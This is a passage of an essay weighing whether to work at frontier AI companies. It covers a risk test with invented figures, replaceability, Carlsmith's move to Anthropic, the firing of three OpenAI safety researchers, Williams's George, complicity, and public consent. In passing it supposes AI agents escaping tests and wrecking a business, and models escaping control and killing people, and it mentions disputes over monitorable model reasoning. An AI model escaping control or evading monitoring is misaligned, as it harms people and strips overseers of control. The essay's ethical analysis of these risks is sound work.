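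The reader is right about the logic, but a theory that approves of replacing everyone alive needs unusually strong support. Hendrycks's warning is also about who holds power. Amodei and OpenAI defend building AI by citing its benefits to people, and most of the public would judge them on those terms. If some of their employees would accept human extinction as long as the successors were happy, those employees are weighing a different tradeoff from the one their company describes.

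Nobody knows whether AIs can be conscious or what a misaligned one would do with the universe, and even a utilitarian with no preference for humans should want to find out before taking an irreversible step. Barnett treats this uncertainty as symmetrical, since an AI civilization could turn out better or worse than ours, but only waiting leaves both options open. If humanity waits and learns that AIs can live good lives, it can still create them and take care that they do, whereas if an AI replaces humanity and turns out to feel nothing, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

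## What difference does one more participant make?

No single company or researcher can decide whether humanity builds powerful AI. If premise (1) is true, powerful AI will arrive whatever they do, and they can change only how soon it arrives and how well it goes.

The more certain a company is of (1), the less it can claim the benefits in (3). If its rivals' AI would find a cure for Alzheimer's disease anyway, the company can't count the cure as a reason to take part. It can count the months by which its own work brings the cure forward, and anything it does to improve the outcome, such as getting the drugs to poor countries or making a catastrophe less likely.

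By the same rule, if others would have created nearly the same risk, the company adds only the difference. But a company that takes full credit for the cures should also accept full responsibility for the danger.

### The participant's test

Taking part makes things better if the risk it removes through care, plus the value of earlier benefits, is greater than the risk it adds through speed. Let *c* be the risk that care removes, *m* the number of months by which the participant brings powerful AI forward, *s* the risk that each of those months adds, and *b* the share of people alive whom each month saves. The condition is

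*c* + *m* × *b* > *m* × *s*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's care cuts the risk of human extinction by 0.5 percentage points, but its entry brings powerful AI forward by three months. If each lost month of safety research adds 0.1 points of risk, the earlier arrival adds 0.3 points, and entry lowers the risk overall. If each lost month adds 0.2 points, the earlier arrival adds 0.6 points, and the company should stay out.

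Entry could also save lives by bringing cures sooner. If AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, having it three months sooner would save 2.5 million lives, about 0.03% of the eight billion people alive. That offsets only 0.03 percentage points of extinction risk, which doesn't change the answer in either case. If AI would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths a year, the same three months would save 15 million lives, or 0.19%, which is enough to favor entry in both cases. The table shows the net effect of entry in expected lives.

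| Deaths AI would prevent | Each month adds 0.1 points of risk | Each month adds 0.2 points of risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 million saved | 8 million lost |
| 10 million a year | 18.5 million saved | 5.5 million lost |
| 60 million a year | 31 million saved | 7 million saved |

Even in the bottom row, speeding up AI does more harm than good. A month without any deaths would save five million people, or 0.06% of the population, so bringing AI forward by a month is worthwhile in itself only if it adds less than 0.06 percentage points of risk. Above that level, the company's entry is justified only if it is careful enough to offset the remaining harm, though the cures reduce how much care that requires.

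Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. If one more year would cut a 10% risk by a fifth, each month would remove about 0.17 percentage points. Losing three months to faster development would then add 0.5 points, exactly what the hypothetical company's care removes. So anyone who values extra time as much as Amodei does can't assume that a careful company passes the test.

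The signs reverse if the company persuades its rivals to slow down, as Amodei now hopes to. A three-month delay would save 24 or 48 million lives in expectation, depending on *s*, and lose at most 15 million.

Counting years of life instead of lives weakens the case for the cures if they only restore a normal lifespan. Most people who die of disease are old. If the 2.5 million would gain ten years each, while an extinction would take an average of 40 years from everyone alive, the cures count for a quarter as much. Counting years makes little difference in the bottom row, however. AI that prevented every death would have to stop aging, so centuries of life would be at stake both for the patients it saved and for the people an extinction killed.

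Counting future people changes the balance much more. If extinction is ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, because it also prevents future lives, the expected harm from the risk grows tenfold, while the value of getting cures three months earlier hardly grows. At 0.2 points a month, entry now then does as much harm as 65 million deaths, even if AI would end all death.

In Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, Benjamin Todd gives preventing extinction priority over speed for the same reason. Todd is a founder of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. He jokes that Verdon, who posts online as Beff Jezos and wants AI built as fast as possible, read the first half of Bostrom's 2003 paper, on what is lost through delay, and got bored before the second half, on extinction.

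### From a company to a researcher

A researcher with a job offer can use the same test, but her share of each figure is much smaller, and the company may hire somebody else if she declines. Suppose the invented company has 1,000 capability researchers, who make its models more powerful, and that together they cause the whole speed-up. At 0.2 points a month, the speed-up causes 48 million deaths in expectation, or 48,000 per researcher. Even on the generous assumption that her replacement would have done nine-tenths as much, she adds 4,800 expected deaths, which is a lot for one job.

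Suppose also that 200 safety researchers are responsible for all the company's care. They save 40 million lives in expectation, which is 200,000 each, or 20,000 after the same allowance. Dividing the credit equally is crude, because the two-hundredth safety researcher probably adds less than the tenth. But one more person usually matters more in a field with few people. Todd estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 people work full time on the danger of losing control of AI, while between 100,000 and a million work on making AI more capable.

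The allowance for replacement may be too generous. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80,000 Hours, 2023; substantially revised in 2024) rejects the excuse that someone else would do the work. A company that offers someone a job probably expects her to do it better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that AI companies are short of talent. If a company would have hired the next candidate as well, the researcher replaces nobody, and the invented figure returns to 48,000.

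The guide recommends jobs at these companies in alignment, safety policy and information security, which includes preventing the theft of models. Security work is probably useful however irresponsible the company is, but the value of a communications job depends on how good the company is. Most other jobs mainly help the company succeed and so speed up AI. The guide advises people to avoid these jobs unless they trust the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about its influence.

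That warning now covers more jobs. In the original version of its guide, 80,000 Hours applied it mainly to work on training very large models more efficiently and to marketing, commercial and fundraising jobs. It thought many junior capability jobs would do no harm. The revised list also includes design, human resources and operations.

One anonymous expert whom 80,000 Hours consulted defends taking a job in AI capabilities research in order to learn. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would increase that number by only a six-thousandth, and the experience might make her much more useful to AI safety later. 80,000 Hours finds some merit in this argument but is wary of it, because people can use the same reasoning to justify unethical acts. A small share of a large harm can also still be large, since a six-thousandth of 48 million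 deaths is 8,000.

A researcher also has to consider what she could do elsewhere. Todd says METR recently described 20 useful projects it would like to carry out, but has enough staff for only two or three. An engineer who ran one of the others would do almost nothing to speed up AI development, whereas a job at an AI company might speed it up. However, some alignment research needs the newest models, and a company is more likely to use a safety method if someone on its staff can build it into the product.

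Demand for such people is rising. 80,000 Hours has stopped advertising senior and mid-career jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change because it thinks AI now calls for "all hands on deck" (*Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board*, 2026). As it steers more people towards AI, it matters more whether their work reduces risk or speeds up AI development.

### Why Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic

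The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes frankly about such a choice in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, before moving to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and thinks Anthropic might play an important part in that.

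He avoids the tension between (1) and (3) by giving up (3). He doesn't believe medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk of developing superintelligence, and he suspects that even a selfish person would do better to wait at least a few years. He thinks the only viable justification is that someone else might develop it anyway.

So he has to rely on the good that Anthropic does, and he thinks it probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He feels worse about AI development when he imagines it without the company. He adds that anyone imagining this should also consider what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He is wary of hopes that depend on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business.

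Carlsmith doesn't think the decision depends on this judgment, because a person can do good at a harmful company. As a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever the company already does, so taking a job at a harmful company does harm. But her own work may have the opposite effect, and he knows safety researchers who he believes are right to work at companies he trusts less than Anthropic.

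His own job illustrates how hard the benefit is to estimate. He recognizes that most of the danger may come from AIs that disobey their instructions, and that better instructions would then achieve little. But he says an AI could also cause a catastrophe by following badly written instructions, and that the work suits his skills. The work probably does little to speed up AI development, though a model with a better character is also a better product.

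One reader called the essay "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and suggested that Carlsmith could do more as a lobbyist or diplomat working for an international treaty. This is a serious suggestion, because a job that does some good can still be the wrong choice if another would do more. Carlsmith says much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more good elsewhere, but he doesn't explain how he weighed the alternatives. He supports a global halt until people know how to build superintelligence safely, and argues that companies can help achieve this by sharing evidence of danger and backing regulation.

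Many people reason as he does, and together they may matter more than any one of them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, discussed this with the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025. Karnofsky expects that if everyone who thinks AI is very dangerous stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly and the world would be worse off overall. He says too many of the remaining developers don't want to slow down and would be delighted to see Anthropic go.

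He may be right, but he concedes that worried people speed up AI, and he doesn't estimate how much their care reduces the risk. His rivals may also be easier to influence than he thought, since Altman and Musk both responded favorably when Amodei called for pacing.

### Can safety research do harm?

Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that even safety researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do more harm than good. Ellen says safety research can't catch up because other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. Methods for inspecting and controlling models also make them easier to sell, and a researcher who reports a dangerous capability may inspire colleagues to build it. Managers can move safety staff to product work, and those who refuse may lose their jobs. A visible safety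 team also helps the company recruit idealists, lobby politicians and attract customers.

Ellen's claim about catching up matters most. If safety research can't succeed, *c* is zero, and even a slight speedup makes the job harmful. Useful research could outweigh the other harms. Todd thinks that much of the disagreement about these jobs is about whether safety research can succeed. People who expect a catastrophe and have no hope for alignment see an indefinite pause as the only option, while those who think humanity will probably avoid a catastrophe are more in favor of working inside the companies to improve the odds.

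80,000 Hours acknowledges that safety work can speed up AI development. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models easier to control but also more useful, which arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours still guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on balance, and it told Ellen that the best career step for some people is to work at one of these AI companies, even outside safety.

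A reader argued that if a worried researcher refuses a safety job, the company will hire someone less skilled and less concerned about safety, and will still advertise its safety team. The reader would even encourage worried people to take capability jobs, because they would see more of what the company is building, and colleagues might take an engineer's fears more seriously than those of a safety researcher, who is expected to worry.

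Ellen answers that this treats the choice as an individual one. If career advisers stopped recommending these companies, a whole community would learn that it should oppose them. That could have far more influence than one person's refusal, but the argument is more useful to a career adviser than to a researcher deciding whether to accept a job. The researcher's refusal won't change what advisers say unless she makes it public or refuses together with others.

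### Influence from inside

Some people take jobs at AI companies hoping to change the company's decisions. 80,000 Hours says this shouldn't be a major reason to join, only a bonus for someone who expects to do good in other ways. An interview on Cognitive Revolution includes a more hopeful argument, that a few people in the right place could make the easiest safety improvements and raise the alarm if something went badly wrong. But Todd observes that people who disagree with a company's mission tend to last only a couple of years, and that almost everyone at OpenAI who was especially worried about safety has left.

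In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons.

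Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight groups, give a different account:

- Korbak was METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, which was his job. The letter says that OpenAI was still developing its policies for such investigations and that he tried to follow them as they stood.
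- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. The letter says that she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, so that people can still check a model's reasoning by reading what it writes as it works. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and board members and senior executives knew about the work. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before its short-term interests.

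The fired OpenAI employees also deny leaking information to the press about a design that would make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They fear that their dismissals will frighten their former colleagues and give OpenAI an excuse to restrict outside evaluators. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies abandoning its safety commitments.

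The researchers describe events in enough detail for OpenAI to contradict them, while OpenAI has given outsiders almost nothing to check. This makes the researchers' account easier to assess, but it may be incomplete, since OpenAI may have evidence it can't publish.

On either account, insiders have some influence, but the company can quickly end it by dismissing them. Korbak helped METR produce a report from which the public learned a great deal about the break-in. If OpenAI is right, people who want to help outside evaluators must obey strict rules about information and can lose their jobs for misjudging them. The researchers' account implies that people can be dismissed even for work that senior executives knew about. Anyone counting on influence during a future crisis should therefore allow for the chance that she will no longer work there when it comes.

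Three dismissals don't show how often this happens, and an insider who quietly wins an argument rarely makes the news. Korbak and colleagues don't tell worried people to stay away either. They count the Hugging Face investigation among their proudest achievements and urge their former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to its mission.

### Pay, status and stock

The people who estimate these risks often have a personal interest in the answer. Todd warns that it is very convenient to conclude that the most beneficial job is at a famous, fast-growing company that pays extremely well. He wants anyone who takes such a job to have a concrete plan and a reason the plan won't work elsewhere.

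A modest bias can reverse the result of the participant's test. Suppose a company's speed adds 0.45 percentage points of risk and its care removes 0.4, but its staff think their care removes 0.5. They will believe they are saving four million lives in expectation when they are causing four million deaths. Staff can make this mistake honestly by slightly overrating their own work, and most of the people they could ask about it also work there.

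Money makes leaving harder too. AI companies often structure pay to reward people for staying, at least for the first few years, and 80,000 Hours reports that some stay longer than they think they should. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial incentives to make departing employees promise not to criticize it. Employees who own shares in their company may also be less inclined to press for anything that would hurt its business.

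A reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable taking shares, since someone who shapes a model's character may have to say that it is unsafe to release and shouldn't lose a fortune by saying so. Carlsmith admits that the risk of bias remains. He plans to live so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares lose their value. He also plans to keep talking to people outside the company who disagree with him. Before he joined, he and Anthropic agreed that he could write freely about AI, apart from his work there, as long as he spoke only for himself.

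Outside advisers can have conflicts of interest too. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and Wiblin notes that this gives him a large financial stake in the company. 80,000 Hours discloses in its guide that Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder. These ties don't make their arguments wrong, but a researcher who wants a second opinion should also ask someone who would gain nothing if she took the job.

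Someone joining an AI company could write down, before she starts, what would make her leave. Carlsmith says he hopes to admit his mistake and leave if he concludes that joining was wrong, but he doesn't name an event that would settle the question. A specific condition, such as the company releasing a model against its own safety team's advice, would be harder to explain away after several years of good pay. In its original guide, 80,000 Hours suggested keeping six to twelve months' living expenses in reserve, which would help her afford to quit.

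## Can building be wrong even if abstaining is worse?

Suppose a researcher has worked honestly through the participant's test, and it favors taking the job. The world will probably go better with her in the job than with her replacement, so premise (4) holds. Premise (5) adds that no moral constraint forbids taking part, and the builders say little to defend it. A critic can accept all their forecasts and still object that the work would betray the researcher's values or make her complicit in other people's recklessness. Many people also feel that nobody may risk eight billion people's lives without their consent.

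### George's job offer

Bernard Williams invented the reluctant chemist mentioned earlier for *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), in which J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism and Williams attacks it. The chemist, George, has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. Poor health rules out some jobs. His wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons.

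The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on whatever George does. If George refuses, the job will go to a man without scruples, who will probably push the research along faster. The older man made the offer partly because this other man alarms him.

A utilitarian would say that George should take the job because his family gains and the weapons research goes more slowly. Williams thinks this reasoning depends on negative responsibility, the idea that people are just as responsible for what they allow or fail to prevent as for what they do themselves. This idea follows from caring only about the state the world ends up in. On this view, if George refuses the job knowing that the outcome will be worse, he is responsible for that outcome, even though another chemist does the work.

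The strong form of the participation argument needs something like the idea of negative responsibility. Under this idea, if a careful company stays out and a careless one destroys the world, the careful company is answerable for a disaster it could have prevented.

The usual reply is that doing harm is worse than letting it happen. Williams agrees that the distinction matters but finds it too unclear to settle hard cases. He asks instead whose plans produce the harm. In the case of Jim and the twenty villagers, Williams writes that if Jim refused the captain's offer and the captain replied "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying, because he has plans of his own and Jim's refusal only leaves him free to carry them out.

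People also have what Williams calls commitments, such as a cause or career they have built their lives around. A utilitarian has to count her own commitments as one set of satisfactions among many, and drop them whenever other people's plans make that the best option. Williams thinks this separates people from their own actions. He calls it an attack on their integrity, in the literal sense of wholeness.

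### What Williams concludes

Readers disagree about Bernard Williams's verdict on the cases of George and Jim. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics class, says that he doesn't claim utilitarianism necessarily gets either case wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) also denies that he is arguing that utilitarianism tells George and Jim to act wrongly. But Williams himself writes that the utilitarian solution to George's case "would be wrong", and that the utilitarian is probably right about Jim's.

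He objects to how utilitarians reach their answers, even when the answers are right. They treat both cases as obvious, and he thinks neither is. The encyclopedia is correct that he doesn't use the cases mainly as counterexamples.

On the utilitarian view, George should take the job. Someone who rejects this view might think that he must refuse, or only that he may refuse. The second position is easier to defend on Williams's grounds, since they concern George's own commitments. A chemist with no objection to such weapons wouldn't betray his commitments by taking the job, though there might be other reasons why he shouldn't.

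Utilitarians can reply that refusing is squeamish, since George avoids doing the work himself but the world gets worse weapons. Williams calls this a powerful charge, especially against Jim, whose feelings matter little compared with nineteen lives. But he thinks it assumes what it needs to prove, because it treats George's reluctance as an unpleasant feeling, when George regards it as a judgment that the work is wrong.

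A utilitarian might try to defend George's refusal by counting the guilt he would feel in the laboratory. Williams rejects this defense because, if taking the job is best, the guilt is irrational by utilitarian standards and deserves little or no weight.

A better reply, from Pomona College, is that George should also ask whether his commitments are worth having. If he wants there to be fewer chemical weapons, taking the job and working slowly would serve that aim better than refusing. His refusal makes sense only if he is also committed to not making them himself, and a utilitarian will ask what is good about a commitment that leaves the world with more of them. One answer is that we are safer if some scientists can't be persuaded to do weapons work by an employer who says that someone worse would take the job. That is a reason to want people like George, but it doesn't show that he should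 refuse when the employer's claim is true.

On nearly every moral view, an emergency can also override a person's commitments, and people who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% believe they are in an emergency.

### How far an AI researcher is like George

| | George | A worried AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| If the person refuses | The laboratory carries on | The company carries on |
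| The replacement | Known to be more zealous | Usually unknown, and perhaps just as careful |
| Other work | Almost none | Plenty, much of it well paid |
| Effect of working slowly | Fewer weapons | Less influence, and probably dismissal |
| Purpose of the work | Weapons | Useful products, and perhaps cures |
| People in danger | Victims of a future war | Everyone, including the researcher |

The promised benefits make the largest difference. A chemical weapon works as intended when it kills people, so George can't want the laboratory to succeed, but an AI researcher can want the cures her company hopes for and fear only that something will go wrong on the way. She may have no commitment against the work. For Amodei, who connects the cures with his father's death, staying out might mean giving up a commitment. An engineer who cannot bring herself to build powerful AI can therefore cite her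 integrity as a reason to refuse, but integrity is not a reason to condemn an engineer who has devoted her life to building it well.

The comparison with George is much closer for someone who thinks the benefits don't yet justify the risk. Carlsmith, who helps design Claude's character, takes that view and would support a global halt. He can't cite the cures to distinguish himself from George, but he can cite his task, which is more like writing a weapons laboratory's safety rules than like making nerve gas. How much this helps him depends on whether the safety rules also help the laboratory make weapons.

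George's poverty matters too. If he has good reason to refuse the job even though his children are suffering, an engineer with several other offers has at least as good a reason. She also can't justify accepting by saying she needs the money.

### Contributing to what others do

Alexander Solzhenitsyn wrote that a person of simple courage might have to let lies come into the world, "but not through me". Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, concludes that a wrong couldn't come through someone who made no difference to it. A principal commits the wrong, and an accomplice contributes to it by influencing what the principal does, but both have to make a causal contribution.

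On this view, a safety researcher isn't complicit in a reckless training run just because her colleagues carried it out. She might be complicit if her work helped them, for instance by making the model easier to sell. Her complicity therefore depends partly on the effects of her work, and her distance from the dangerous work doesn't settle the question.

Who counts as the principal wrongdoer depends on how the harm happens. If a terrorist uses a company's model to design a virus, the terrorist is the principal and the company is at most an accomplice. If a model escapes control and kills people, the company looks more like the principal, unless the model itself is a responsible agent. A company whose entry makes its rivals cut corners may be an accomplice to their carelessness, even if its own work is faultless.

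A person can contribute to something that would have happened anyway. Gardner gives the example of a burglar who borrows tools but could have got in without them. The lender is still an accomplice if the tools helped with this burglary. Similarly, an engineer whose code goes into a dangerous model has contributed to that model, even if another engineer would have written something just as good.

He then turns to the arms dealer who says that somebody else would make the sale. The dealer prevents the sales his competitors would have made, but Gardner denies that this cancels the sales he makes himself. The dealer has to answer for his own sales in a way that he doesn't have to answer for his competitors'. "Justifying one's wrongs is not cancelling them", Gardner writes. The dealer may cite the sales he prevented as a justification, but only if he made his own in order to prevent them, and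 most dealers who use this excuse are in the business for money.

The builders give different reasons. Musk's wish to be a participant rather than a spectator doesn't meet this condition, and Hinton offered his "normal excuse" as a consolation after the work was done. Amodei's is the right kind of reason, since he says a careful company can lower the risk. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks his worry "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because he was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Most people have mixed motives, so requiring a pure one would be too strict. A fairer test is whether Amodei would stop if he no longer thought his company reduced the danger.

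Gardner's condition is less convincing as a rule about which companies should build AI. If two companies took identical precautions and reduced everyone's risk equally, one to save lives and the other for profit, it would be odd to want only the second to stay out. Their motives don't change how safe anyone is today, though they help us judge the people who run each company and predict what it will do when precautions stop being profitable.

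Gardner does not generally favor refusing, either. He imagines kidnappers who will torture a hundred people unless he tortures one, and suggests that torturing the one is the only justified course. He sympathizes with the view that people should care about others' wrongs as much as their own. On that view, failing to prevent a wrong can even make someone an accomplice.

He limits this mainly because people can usually control their own conduct better than anyone else's. The limit protects a researcher who turns down a job, since she has little control over what the company does next. It gives less protection to a company that could change how a whole industry behaves.

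### A justified act can leave a debt

The philosopher Joel Feinberg described a hiker who is caught in a blizzard, breaks into a locked cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. Burning the furniture was justified as the lesser evil, and hardly anyone would blame the hiker. But nearly everyone thinks the hiker should pay the owner for the loss.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related example from Williams, in which a driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams thinks it would be obtuse to tell the driver that he needn't feel bad because he wasn't to blame. What people have done matters to them, even when they could not have done better.

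Even if an AI company was right to build potentially dangerous AI, it would still owe something to people its models harmed. Suppose one of its agents escapes from a test and wrecks a small business. The owner can accept that the company built the agent because abstaining would have been worse, and still ask it to pay for the damage.

Owing a debt doesn't show that building was wrong, because the hiker owes one even though he was right to enter the cabin. But we would judge him differently if he had got into the emergency by ignoring a storm warning to beat a rival to the summit. Williams concedes that examples like Jim's leave out how the person got into the crisis. A company may now be choosing the lesser evil and still have helped create that choice by helping to start the AI race.

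Compensation would also be impossible after human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay. A company that risks contributing to extinction can help the people it endangers only beforehand, by reducing the danger or giving them a say in whether to accept it.

### Asking the passengers

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi carrying you and your two closest relatives towards a canal bridge that has begun to lift. The annoyed driver asks, "Shall we try and jump it?" Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would say no.

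Häggström compares the taxi driver to Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release OpenAI's GPT-5, and thinks three differences give Altman a greater duty of restraint. The taxi passengers know the probability of a crash, but nobody had a reliable estimate of the model's risk. Altman's decision might also endanger eight billion people rather than the four in the taxi, and he had asked almost none of them, while the driver at least asks his passengers.

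The case explains why consent seems important. The passengers' lives are theirs, and the driver has no right to risk them, even on a bet he thinks is good. Likewise, doctors may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would lengthen her life. Bostrom's comparison of humanity to a heart patient leaves out the patient's ability to refuse surgery.

But the case is unusually easy, since nobody should risk death to save five minutes. If one passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital was across the canal, all of them might accept a 1% risk. The case also leaves out the rival on whom the participation argument depends. Suppose a drunk man will seize the wheel and jump the bridge unless the sober driver makes the jump first. The passengers would probably want the sober driver to do it, although they would much rather get out of the car.

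The medical standard of consent is hard to apply to powerful AI because nobody can opt out of a project that affects the whole world. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks that people haven't given informed consent unless they have the right to opt out. If everyone had that right over such a project, each person would have a veto. Even if only one person in ten million objected to powerful AI, 800 people could each forbid it. The same rule would have stopped much of the technological progress that has made people richer.

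Häggström therefore appeals instead to democratic consent. Even if AI never gets out of control, he expects it to upend the labor market and transform the rest of society, so he thinks companies need the public's agreement to go ahead. That would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. Writing in August 2025, he thought neither condition was met anywhere.

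This is a sensible retreat, but it gives up part of what made the taxi case persuasive, because a passenger who votes against the jump and loses still goes over the bridge. Democracies do impose some risks on people who voted against them, for instance by setting speed limits and licensing nuclear power plants, but usually within their own borders. The leading AI companies are in the United States, and Americans are only about 4% of the world's population and can't consent for everyone else.

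### What the public has said

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, signed it.

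The statement's second condition is separate from the first, so even a superintelligence that scientists considered safe would have to wait until the public wanted it. The statement doesn't specify how much support would be enough or who would measure it. It also calls for a ban that applies to everyone, which leaves open what one company should do while no ban exists.

A petition attracts people who already agree with it, so polls are better evidence of what the public thinks. Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, surveyed 1,000 registered American voters in late September 2026. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that the survey defined superintelligent AI as "smarter than humans at nearly everything" and gave scientific research, strategy and persuasion as examples. Of those surveyed, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61%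 thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

That same month, the Associated Press and the research organization NORC asked 2,140 American adults about the speed of AI development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that majorities of both parties answered "too fast", with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. A poll described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

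About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. Just under half said the same about competing with China, which is one of the main reasons builders give for not slowing down.

These results suggest that Americans haven't agreed to a race for superintelligence and that most would refuse if asked. They don't show what people think of the participation argument, because none of the questions mentioned it. Some of the 58% might say yes if a pollster asked, "If other companies will build superintelligent AI anyway, should a more careful company build it too?"

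Elections haven't settled the matter either. AI featured in the campaign for the November midterms, but Labow reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle it well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. When so many people distrust both parties on AI, it is hard to treat the vote as consent.

In Williams's story, the captives understand the situation and beg Jim to accept the captain's offer. Williams doesn't base his verdict on their begging, but it removes the suspicion that Jim would be acting without their agreement. No AI company has that agreement from the people it endangers.

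### Driving to work

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Nicholas Decker replies that we risk strangers' lives all the time, since we might run someone over on the way to work or give them the flu by talking to them. If those acts are permissible, he argues, risking other people's deaths can't be wrong in itself. He thinks anyone who then argues about which risks are small enough has conceded that only consequences matter.

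The first step is right, but the second doesn't follow. Someone can hold that large risks need permission and tiny ones don't, just as it is wrong to take a neighbor's car without asking but not to brush against his sleeve in a crowd. Deciding how large a risk must be before it needs permission requires numbers, but not the belief that only consequences matter.

Hubinger's estimate also puts the yearly risk from AI at about 90 times the risk from driving. Roughly 40,000 people die on American roads each year in a population of about 340 million, so all drivers together impose a yearly risk of about one in 8,500 on each person. He estimates a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, which is equivalent to at least 1% a year.

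Driving also has some safeguards that AI lacks. Most people who bear its risks also benefit from it, and legislatures set the rules. Drivers must pass a test and, in most places, carry insurance to pay for any harm they do.

Decker also points out that everyone alive will die anyway unless AI prevents it, so he thinks extinction would only rearrange deaths that were already coming. Taken alone, this argument would also excuse murder, since the victim would have died eventually too. One reader objected that if the standard is the welfare of people now alive, bringing their deaths forward is very serious.

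His better argument is about consent. He believes everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in return for a chance of immortality. He may be right, at least if the risk is small enough, and no poll described here included that trade. But a surgeon can't skip asking a patient for consent just because most people in her position would agree. If living people's preferences are what counts, as Decker says, the natural next step is to find out what they are.

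### Deaths from waiting

People who will die of diseases that AI might have cured haven't consented to a delay. If imposing death without permission is wrong, a defender of building can say that abstaining is wrong for the same reason.

This reply treats failing to help as equivalent to imposing a risk, the doctrine Williams rejects. The two also differ in whether they require consent. A patient has a right to refuse an operation, but no right to make a particular surgeon invent one. Similarly, a company that decides not to build AI does nothing to her that would need her permission. She may volunteer for a dangerous experimental drug because she bears most of the danger, but she can't consent to a dangerous AI on behalf of everyone else it would put at risk.

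The reply is much stronger against a government that forbids anyone to build. Such a government would stop people willing to help her, and she could fairly demand that it count her life. Democratic consent would give a vote to her and to everyone who would rather not take the risk, without giving either side a veto.

### Protecting people who never agreed

A builder can best answer the demand for consent if it lowers the total risk. Suppose the careful company in the earlier example, which cuts the risk of extinction from 12% to 10%, does so by reducing the risk from other builders to 7% while adding 3% with its own AI. Everyone on Earth is then safer, and it would be strange for people to insist on their right to be asked first.

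They might still object to the 3%, because the company's AI could kill everyone in a world where the careless developers would have got lucky. But nobody can tell in advance who would gain if the company abstained, and building improves each person's chance of survival. The company is therefore unlike a bomber who kills 100 civilians to save 101 other people, since the bomber makes some people worse off for the sake of others.

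The reply succeeds only if the total really falls. The sober driver could be wrong about the other man being drunk, or about his own skill, and each of several rival companies may believe that it is the sober one. The passengers would want someone other than the driver to check. Karpf doubts that evaluators can do this when they work inside an AI company at its invitation. Bank supervisors also work among the staff they oversee, but the law requires banks to have them and can punish a bank that misbehaves. An evaluator who depends on the company for access, and may hope for a much better-paid job there, is in a weaker position to contradict it.

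Consent might therefore take a more modest form than a vote on superintelligence. The public could authorize an independent body to decide whether a company is right that its work reduces the risk. People would still not have agreed to the danger, but they would no longer have to take the company's word that abstaining would make it greater.

### What survives

The strong form is easier to refute, because a critic only has to show that there is one acceptable reason for refusing the work. George has such a reason if his opposition to the work is serious and lasting, and so does an AI researcher with the same objection. The strong form could still apply to someone who has no such objection and could greatly reduce the danger with little personal sacrifice, but there are probably few people like that.

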